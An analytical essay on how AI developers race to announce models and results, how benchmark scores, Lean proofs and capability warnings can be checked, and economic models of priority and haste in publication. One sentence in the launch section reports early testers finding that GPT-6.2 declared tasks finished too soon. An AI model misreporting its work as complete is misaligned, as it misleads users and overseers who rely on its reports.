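# Competition between AI developers, the timing of their announcements and the accuracy of reported results

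## What AI developers announce and how each claim can be checked

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and much of that competition takes place through public announcements of new models, record scores and newly proved theorems. Being first tends to bring attention, but it takes time to check a result, describe it fairly and find out who did the earlier work. A company that spends a week on these tasks may find that a rival has announced first.

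Three companies released models under seven names between 9 and 18 November 2026, although two of those names, Fable and Mythos, refer to one underlying model with different safeguards. Google had already opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

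Developers also announce results from internal models, which they use but have not released. On 4 September Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in a language a computer can check. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been working towards the same goal, described this on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026). On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which became the subject of a dispute. On 6 October it published hundreds of mathematical papers at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model that the company hoped to release.

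### Five kinds of announcement

How thoroughly an outsider can check a claim depends mostly on the type of claim. The times below are rough, and those for competitions and warnings are estimates based on what the checks involve.

| Announcement | Who holds the evidence | What an outsider needs | Rough time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model launch | The developer before launch, any user afterwards | Access to the version on sale, and tasks to try on it | Hours or days for test scores, weeks for faults in daily use |
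| Benchmark score | Whoever ran the test, often the developer | The tasks, the scoring rule, the settings and the model | Hours or days for a released model; no rerun of an internal one |
| Competition result | The developer has the record of the run, the organisers have the marking scheme | The full answers, qualified markers, and evidence about time limits and human help | Days for the answers; the conditions may stay closed |
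| Mathematical or scientific result | Anyone, once the full argument or data are public | A complete computer-checkable proof and a large computer, or experts in the field | About a day in a good case, months or longer without such a proof |
| Warning about a dangerous capability | The developer and the partners it approves | The model with its safeguards off, specialist skill and a safe place to test | No fixed time, since the developer decides who gets access |

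A model launch is the easiest to check in principle, because customers can try the product. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published scores for Gemini 4 Neon on its launch day. Its report, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), ranked the model third overall, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and found that it took about 21 minutes and cost $6.44 per task. Scores miss some problems. Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that early testers of GPT-6.2 met unproductive loops and tasks that the model declared finished too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, which would mean that they had tested a slightly different version from the one that went on sale.

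Developers usually publish a system card with a launch, reporting the model's capabilities, safety tests and risks. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2, for instance, refers readers to the system card for testing methods and safety results. The card is the fullest account an outsider is likely to get, but the developer writes it. Users can repeat some of the capability tests on the public model, but not the tests that the developer ran with the safeguards off.

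A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores or by users' votes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as a signal with two sources of error:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *s* is the published score and *q* is the quality people want to know about. *ξ* is bias, the part of a score that comes from something other than ability. It grows when test questions have leaked into the training data (contamination) or when a developer has tuned its model to the test. *ε* is random noise, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes the leading models. As *B* falls, the same noise makes the score less precise.

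Benchmarks become less valid as AI models improve. In Esposito and Zhang's formal model, a task is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, because a task that they all solve or all fail can't distinguish between them. The argument rests on assumed functions and doesn't give a rate of decline, but examples are easy to find. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the best agents already score 98% on one set of 52 office tasks, which leaves only two percentage points to measure further improvement.

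Small differences are also suspect because a change in grading can shift the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that combines nine evaluations, with an AI model doing some of the grading. When the firm moved its grading checks to a newer model in August 2026, most index scores shifted by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7 points. In November, Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on the index, which neither I nor most buyers would call a lead in any practical sense.

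Competition results have an advantage over benchmarks because the problems are new, so the model cannot have been trained on them. Qualified people can also mark the answers once the developer publishes them. The run itself is harder to check because an outsider does not know how many attempts the model made, who chose the answer to submit, or whether anyone helped. A full account may come long afterwards. According to the Lean project's news timeline, the *Nature* paper on Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad appeared in November 2025, more than a year after the contest.

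Mathematical claims are an exception because others can check a proof without access to the model that produced it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a core program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof by fixed rules of logic, which are the same for a professor and an unreleased AI model. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians, and that his main reason for using it is Mathlib, its shared library of checked mathematics.

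The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also by Buzzard, gives an example that resembles Fermat's Last Theorem. A line of code asserts that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* does not equal *cⁿ*. This is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, and would only reject a proof of it. Of the roughly 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

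A person who reads that a proof was "checked in Lean" needs to establish that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles, that the code proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. These checks can be done quickly, as they were for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, on 20 November 2026. The log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the code had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC that day and that an independently written checker had accepted the whole proof by 19:05. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

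Understanding the proof takes longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers, and its draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Checking can also require equipment that few people own. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

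Lean proofs used to take a lot of work to produce. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's model formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. So for many results, a developer can now choose between announcing immediately and waiting a week or two to include a proof that anyone can run.

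Even a perfect proof leaves most questions about an internal model unanswered, because outsiders have no access to the model. They cannot give it the problem again, count its failures or see how much guidance it needed. OpenAI published some of this information with its October papers: ten summaries of the model's reasoning, figures on how many problems it had attempted, and an estimate that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Those numbers are useful, but readers have to trust OpenAI that they are accurate. When a developer reports a benchmark score from an internal model, readers have only the developer's word for it.

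Warnings are the hardest announcements to check. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post from June, warned that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage in the wrong hands. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on, and released Mythos 5, with some of them off, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The post also said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, so the warning was also a claim to lead the field. Hardly anyone outside that group could test either claim. The restriction was sensible if the warning was right, but it meant that most readers had to take the warning on trust.

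### Priority and its dates

Priority is recognition as the first to obtain a result. Its date can be unclear because a team finds a result on one day, verifies it on another, perhaps shows it to a few people in confidence, and publishes it later still. Two teams can therefore each be first, depending on which date is used.

Academic journals print several dates for a paper. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) was submitted on 6 March 2025, accepted on 23 June and published on 15 July. A company's blog post normally has one date, and when an internal model finds a result, the date of discovery exists only in the company's own records. The publication date can also be unclear. A coffee shop in Islington revealed the Fermat formalization on Instagram an hour before Anthropic did. Constantin dates the release of Gemini 4 Argon to 30 September, but Google opened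 it to everyone only on 13 October, so anyone who claims that a model launched before or after Argon needs to specify which date they mean.

A research team is scooped when someone else is first to publish a result the team was working on. One remedy is an embargo, an agreement or request not to announce before a set time. An embargo works if everyone has accepted it and understands the time in the same way. A dispute over these conditions followed the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad.

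### What accuracy means

An announcement can be accurate in four ways: the claim is true, the developer states the conditions, the comparison with rivals is fair, and the developer credits earlier work. It can be accurate in one of these ways and not in another.

The simplest claim is that a result is true. Alpöge's proof is correct, but three of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release were wrong and were retracted because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code.

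Test conditions matter most when the claim is a score. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a score of 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at "Xhigh" effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into each task. According to the notes, Anthropic's own models generally ran with safeguards on, and the company ran one of the robotics tests itself. Without such details, a reader could not repeat the test or know whether the product on sale would behave the same way.

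A developer can disclose every test condition and still publish an uneven comparison. The same table gives Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1% on FrontierCode at medium effort, while Artificial Analysis has tested Carbon at a high setting. On a cybersecurity benchmark, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%, but according to a footnote, each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the gap may reflect the tasks as much as the models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, and noted that Fable's leaderboard results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. Comparisons also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's table has a column for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI replaced as its flagship eight days after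 Fable 5.2 came out.

Credit is the easiest to neglect, because an announcement can omit it and still be true. The Riemann proof could be checked in a day partly because Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll's project had added the theory of the zeta function to that library, which has more than 700 contributors by Hales's count. A headline that names only Claude omits all of them. OpenAI promised to improve the citations in future releases on the same day it published its October papers, which suggests it thought the citations in the October papers could be better.

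## What a developer gains by being first

A developer that announces first may gain scientific credit, press attention, customers, recruits, investment and some influence on policy. Economists have measured the value of scientific credit fairly well, but in biology rather than AI. The available figures on customers and share prices mostly show what a company gains from having a better or newer model, rather than from being first.

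### Scientific credit

The sociologist Robert K. Merton wrote in 1957 that the only property right a scientist has in a discovery is other people's recognition that she made it. A theorem can't be patented and sold the way a drug can. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in 1994 that credit therefore provides much of the incentive that profit provides elsewhere. In their account, the first team gets so much more credit because, once a result is public, a slower team can't prove that it would have succeeded without reading the winner's paper. Even people who would like to share the credit have no good way to do so.

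A reward for coming first encourages speed. It also encourages disclosure, because a scientist has to publish to receive it, and an unpublished proof loses most of its value if someone else publishes one first. However, the reward also leads rivals to duplicate each other's work and keep quiet about it until it is finished, and they may rush it.

This theory only partly fits AI developers, because they can take credit for a result while keeping the internal model behind it private. The reward for being first therefore probably pushes them towards speed about as strongly as it pushes academics, but rather less strongly towards disclosure.

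Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much credit scientists miss out on when another team publishes first. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to upload a structure there before they publish it. The archive records the upload date but hides the data until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein counted it as a race if two teams had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first won, and the other was scooped. Since the losers had already finished their work, they would probably have been first if their rivals hadn't existed.

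The method found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine, but Irvine uploaded its structure first, on 27 March 2013. Leiden uploaded its own a week later, and the archive released it two months after Irvine's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations over five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

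On average, being scooped did less harm than one might expect. Scooped projects were 2.6% less likely to reach publication. Their papers appeared in journals with impact factors 0.19 standard deviations lower, and were nearly 20% less likely to get into a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, so the losing paper still got 44% of the pair's citations. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, since it fell to 4% when Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. Editors therefore seem to care much more about novelty than readers do.

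Reputation also affected how credit was divided. A well-known lab that scooped an obscure one received 65% of the two papers' citations, but when an obscure lab scooped a well-known one, it received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. If AI works the same way, most people may remember Google's result even if a small company got there a week earlier.

Differences in team quality are unlikely to explain much of the effect. Hill and Stein compared the teams' experience and prestige and found the outcomes hard to predict, with weaker teams often beating stronger ones. It is less clear how well the numbers apply to AI. A protein has one correct structure, just as a theorem is either proved or not, so the losing team's paper is easy to ignore. But a repeated proof is less useful than a repeated experiment, which has some value as a check, so the penalty for losing could be larger in mathematics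 than in biology.

Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they thought would happen if a rival beat them. The scientists were far too pessimistic.

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

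The expected loss from being scooped, calculated as the chance of being scooped multiplied by the citations lost, is about 16% on the scientists' estimates and about 0.6% on the data. Their estimates therefore overstate the danger some 25 times. Of the structural biologists surveyed, 80% rarely or never circulate findings before publication, so they have little chance to learn how close their rivals are. AI developers know even less about each other's internal models. Their fears could be just as exaggerated, though nobody has given them the same survey.

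### Customers

Customers pay for a model that does their work well and have no reason to care which developer was first. A developer therefore gains from being first only while its rivals have nothing as good.

A new model can attract spending quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. About two weeks later, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model they choose, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

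One would expect the largest shift on OpenRouter, however. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) found in OpenRouter's records up to April 2026 that 70% of users had tried at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. Such users can switch in an afternoon. The paper estimates that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. Large companies switch more slowly, which is one reason some investors told Reuters that Astra was no great threat to Anthropic.

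Kitson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% that quarter, from 145% in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this was partly because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while a rival's model, Astra, was impressive. He also mentions problems with data retention and claims that demand is seasonal. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, so it can hardly explain most of the slowdown. Anthropic still took in about $17 billion that quarter, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, according to figures in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

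*Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an unsigned analysis by Synopticon Research, attempts a broader measurement using 392 record benchmark scores from between February 2023 and March 2026. It compares each company's share of OpenRouter traffic in the eight weeks before a record with its share in the four weeks after. Anthropic's share rose by 49% on average and OpenAI's by 17%, while Google's rise of 4% could easily have been chance. OpenAI's median change was slightly negative, so a few large increases produced its average.

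A worse problem is that the analysis counts every benchmark separately, so one launch that breaks five records counts as five events. The clearest sign is that Microsoft's four events all have exactly the same effect on the share price, as one would expect if they came from a single launch. Counting this way makes the results look much more certain than they are. New models also arrive with advertising and price changes, and the analysis cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the product. It does suggest that usage tends to change within weeks of a launch, which fits the Astra episode.

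### Investors

Share prices are a natural measure of what investors think a lead is worth. Researchers have had to study companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither was publicly traded until Anthropic listed in late 2026.

Most researchers have used event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return that market movements would predict. Terada's *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* found that the release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on the shares of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. By contrast, *OpenAI's technological announcements*, by Chou, Chen and He, found that AI-related shares in Taiwan did better than those of similar firms around OpenAI's announcements. Borri and colleagues found that, in the five days around a release by a leading developer, the shares that most closely follow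 growth in AI use beat those that follow it least closely by 1.7%. After standard adjustments, the difference was 0.9% and only weakly significant.

Announcements can also hurt companies that don't build AI models. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) describes how shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell after Anthropic announced tools for legal work. This evidence shows that investors treat AI announcements as news, but not what the announcing company gained or what it would have lost by waiting a week.

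*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) comes closest to a test of coming second. It compares market reactions to two Chinese models that roughly matched the leaders without overtaking them. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17% over the period Taboga examines. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the largest falls were in the shares of two rival Chinese AI companies, Zhipu (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Futures that tracked the value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both still private, fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga stresses that these figures describe market movements and do not estimate what caused them. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges,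 and thin trading may have distorted their prices.

Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to 1 December 2026, from about $82 to more than $110. Pejic attributes this to the company's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Index funds have to buy a share when it joins their index, so the price alone doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the encryption news.

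Anthropic had to disclose the risks it foresaw in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic warns there that differences between advanced models may narrow, and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors, as Kitson reports. Mowshowitz points to a stronger claim, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI.

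Warnings like these are limited evidence, because companies have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of them in a filing of roughly 300. But the warning about safety is useful because it shows that Anthropic itself thinks caution could make it fall behind competitors. The filing also includes a more concrete figure, that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped releasing models would therefore be in trouble fairly soon. The figure is much weaker evidence that a delay of a week or two would matter, since many of the customers using those models were probably existing ones who had moved to a newer Claude.

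### Press attention, recruits and policy

In principle, press attention is easy to measure by comparing the coverage of two developers that announced the same result a few days apart, as Hill and Stein compared citations. The DeepSeek episode suggests that a launch doesn't always get attention straight away. Taboga notes that R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and figures on its use had circulated.

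Being first is said to help a developer recruit, because the best researchers want to work for whoever is ahead. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argues similarly that the first of the two companies to sell shares to the public could gain an immediate advantage in securing talent, chips and data centres. This is a plausible prediction, not a measurement, and it concerns being first to the stock market. Figures on how many job offers candidates accept before and after a rival's launch would be better evidence.

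Having a leading model may help a developer get access to policymakers, but it evidently doesn't make the government agree with the developer. The evidence for both points is anecdotal. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google were among those who met President Trump at the White House in September 2026 to discuss AI, and the head of a lab two years behind would probably not have been invited. But in February of that year, despite Anthropic's strong position, Trump said that he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose.

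### The case that being first is worth little

A lead in AI rarely lasts, as the run of launches in November 2026 suggests. Investors who spoke to Reuters that September had expected the leader to keep changing. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average. A developer therefore has to earn most of what it gains by being first quickly, unlike a patent holder, whose protection can last up to twenty years.

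Developers that come later can also catch up cheaply. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of the price of o1-preview for it. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. A model can sell well without ranking first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis' index at its launch, but demand was so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions, and within days it was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion.

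Leading developers still receive much of what customers spend. On Vercel, a platform that sends requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Kitson. Customers will evidently pay more for a model they think is better. Developers therefore have a reason to make better models, but being first helps only if the lead lasts long enough for them to sign contracts.

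A false claim should also damage a company's reputation, which would make hasty announcements less attractive. This deterrent is weaker when outsiders can't easily check the claim, as with an internal model or a company's own costs. DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself, and later analyses raised doubts about them, but by then the market had reacted. Use of Chinese models still rose sharply over the next eighteen months. The doubts don't prove that the figures were wrong, but they don't seem to have done much commercial damage either.

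### How large the premium is

The best estimate is that finishing first with a scientific result brings about 27% more citations than finishing just behind. No comparable figure exists for AI developers, because none of these studies covers two companies that released the same thing a few days apart. The benefit of being first could be close to zero if rivals match the model within a month, but considerable if the launch comes just as large customers are choosing a supplier or investors are valuing the company.

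Even a tiny premium would be worth a lot of money to companies of this size. Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so 1% of its value is $15 billion. If executives believe that announcing a week earlier has a one in a hundred chance of producing a gain of that size, the week is worth $150 million to them on average, far more than it costs to have a few experts check a result.

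## When to stop checking and publish

A developer with a new result can publish it now, or keep checking and risk a rival publishing first. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each rival chooses when to act, and waiting improves the result but may mean losing first place. Competition makes developers hurry, and how much checking they give up depends on how close the rival is, how fast checking finds mistakes and how damaging a mistake would be.

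### A simple model

The following model is an original illustration with invented numbers. It is much cruder than the published theories, but readers can work through it with a calculator.

A developer has a result that is wrong with probability *w*. If there is an error, the developer finds it by checking at rate *μ* per day, so the chance that it is still undetected after *t* days is exp(−*μt*). A rival publishes the same result at rate *λ* per day, so the chance that the rival has not published after *t* days is exp(−*λt*). A correct result earns *V* for the developer that publishes first and *sV* for the one that publishes second, where *s* is between 0 and 1. A developer that publishes a wrong result loses *L*. One that finds an error does not publish and earns nothing.

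Suppose the developer plans to publish on day *t*. If the result is correct, it earns *V* with probability exp(−*λt*) and *sV* otherwise. If the result is wrong, it loses *L* unless checking has found the error by then. On average it earns

(1 − *w*)*V*[*s* + (1 − *s*)exp(−*λt*)] − *wL* exp(−*μt*)

More checking reduces the expected cost of errors by *wμL* exp(−*μt*) per day, and reduces the expected credit by (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*λV* exp(−*λt*) per day. When *μ* is greater than *λ*, the benefit shrinks faster than the cost, and the developer should stop when they are equal. That happens on day

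*t*\* = ln[*wμL* / ((1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)*λV*)] / (*μ* − *λ*)

If this number is negative, the developer should publish at once. (When *λ* is greater than *μ*, it should either publish at once or give up on coming first and check until it is certain.)

Let *w* = 0.2, *V* = *L* = 10, *s* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.3, so that checking takes a little over three days on average to find an error. The benefit of checking starts at 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 per day, and the expected loss from delay is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 × *λ* = 4*λ* per day. If a rival is about 50 days away on average (*λ* = 0.02), the developer checks for ln(7.5)/0.28 = 7.2 days. The table shows this case and five others.

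| Situation | *λ* | *μ* | Time spent checking | Published results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival | 0.02 | 0.3 | 7.2 days | 2.8% |
| Closer rival | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.0 days | 12% |
| Very close rival | 0.15 | 0.3 | None | 20% |
| Very close rival, checking ten times faster | 0.15 | 3 | About 19 hours | 2.2% |
| Very close rival, second place worth 80% of first | 0.15 | 0.3 | 6.1 days | 3.8% |
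| Very close rival, errors twice as costly | 0.15 | 0.3 | 4.6 days | 5.9% |

Once the rival is about a week away, the developer doesn't check at all, even though one result in five is wrong. Faster checking fixes this almost completely. The developer then checks for less than a day and still publishes fewer errors than the unhurried developer in the first row.

The developer loses little by checking for longer. At *λ* = 0.1, its best plan earns 6.2 on average. Checking for 7.2 days instead would earn 5.7, a loss of about 7%, and would cut the share of wrong results from 12% to 2.8%. Most readers would want the developer to accept that loss, but the developer chooses the publication date, and *L* includes only harm to the developer.

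Some results need little further checking. OpenAI retracted only about 0.4% of the papers in its October release. If *w* were that low before the final checks, and everything else were the same, the developer would be better off publishing immediately unless its rival was more than a year away.

The developer has to guess *λ* and *s*, and a bad guess can do as much damage as a real rival. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed thought that a scooped paper loses nearly three times as many citations as it actually does. If citations were all that mattered, a developer with a very close rival would check for nearly six days if it used the true figure, but not at all if it used the biologists' estimate.

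### How haste spreads between rivals

A rival also decides how long to check. If it checks for less time because it expects competition, it publishes sooner, which raises the *λ* the first developer faces.

Suppose two developers each need five days on average to find a result and then check it for a fixed time. Each roughly approximates the other's *λ* as one divided by the average number of days until the other publishes. If the first developer expects the second to check for 7.2 days, it faces a *λ* of about 0.08 and checks for only 2.8 days. The second foresees this and checks for 0.9 days. The first then does best by not checking at all, and neither has a reason to resume checking.

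If finding the result takes fifty days instead of five, the same steps lead each developer to settle on about 7.6 days of checking, because a few days more or less of checking has little effect on when a long project ends. Mutual haste is therefore worst when discoveries come quickly, as they increasingly do with AI. But checking can get faster too, and with *μ* = 3, even developers who need only five days to find a result settle on about 18 hours of checking.

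The model leaves out a good deal. Real checkers find the easy mistakes first, so *μ* should fall over time. They can often repair an error instead of abandoning the result. A developer that has already lost the race no longer has a reason to hurry, yet in the model it keeps to its planned date. Developers could also publish early with a clear warning that they haven't finished checking, which may be the best option when a result is useful even in rough form.

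### What economists have proved about preemption

Much of the theory began with models of companies deciding when to adopt a new technology. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm that adopts before its rival makes substantial profits at the rival's expense, but waiting may make adoption cheaper. The firms commit to their adoption dates in advance, much as the developer does above.

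Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when firms can react to each other. Suppose a firm would ideally adopt on day 20 and going first is valuable. Its rival can then gain by adopting on day 19, which gives the first firm a reason to adopt on day 18, and so on. With two firms, this continues until adopting early enough to be first is worth no more than going second. The result doesn't extend to every market with more than two firms.

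Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception when firms gain little from preemption. Both firms can then wait for the later date that suits them best, because neither has a reason to move earlier. If AI developers gain little by announcing a week earlier, they could take their time without any formal agreement, provided each believes the gain is small and expects the others to wait.

A firm adopting a new technology can see that its rival has opened a new factory, but a scientist usually can't see that a rival has had an idea. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a race in which researchers have breakthroughs in private and choose how long to develop them before publishing. With two equally able researchers, there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that neither would want to change. Improving researchers' ability to discover ideas has a contrasting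 effect on quality to improving their ability to develop them. Similarly, in the model above, a quicker rival reduces accuracy and quicker checking improves it.

Bobtcheff and colleagues found that when researchers differ in ability, those who discover faster also let their ideas mature for longer, probably because their rivals are slower and they have time to wait. If AI developers behave the same way, the company trying to catch up is a bigger worry than the leader.

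These theories assume that people choose their dates deliberately. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) built a computer simulation of scientists who compete to be first with a statistically significant result and whose research habits evolve. The scientists can collect larger samples, which makes their studies better at detecting real effects but takes longer and gives rivals more time to scoop them. Over time, the population moved towards smaller samples and less reliable research. So a field can become careless without anyone intending it, if the people who rush are the ones who succeed.

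In the simulation, a larger reward for coming second weakened the effect, and so did making each study take more work to set up. The extra setup work presumably helped because a scientist who has put a lot of work into setting up a study gains less by cutting it short and starting another. AI tends to reduce this work, since a company can start a model on a new problem almost immediately.

In some theories, competition doesn't reduce quality. In Felgenhauer's *Competition for publication-based rewards*, researchers can get publishable results through informative experiments or manipulation, both of which take effort. More competition lowers each researcher's expected reward, so manipulation may no longer be worth the effort. It also discourages researchers from running too many experiments in private. A crowded field could therefore produce fewer fabricated results but more rushed ones.

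### Haste in protein research

The best evidence about real scientists again comes from the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used it to test whether scientists do worse work on the proteins that attract the most competition.

In their model, a scientist who works on a project for time *m* achieves quality *Q*(*m*), which rises ever more slowly. The project has potential *P*, and *r* is the rate at which delay reduces its value. If *π* is the chance of winning and the first and second teams receive shares *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ of the credit, the scientist chooses *m* to maximise

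exp(−*rm*) *P* *Q*(*m*) [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂]

*P* multiplies her payoff whether she hurries or takes her time, so a project's importance gives her no direct reason to hurry. But a more important project attracts more rivals, so she is less likely to publish first if she takes her time. Scientists therefore rush their most important projects, which end up being their lowest-quality work.

Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 proteins, using the first structure deposited for each. They estimated a protein's potential by predicting its citations from facts scientists would know beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They measured quality by combining three scores: how much detail the X-ray data showed, how well the proposed structure fitted data the scientist had set aside, and how many parts of the structure bent at implausible angles. The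 archive calculates or validates these scores itself, so scientists can't inflate them.

In the study, proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were over 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished their work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects led by the same scientist, so it can't be explained entirely by careless people choosing fashionable proteins.

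Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could explain the quality gap. Adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the gap by only about 10%, but these adjustments may miss some kinds of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide range of proteins and care less about being first. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for the other laboratories.

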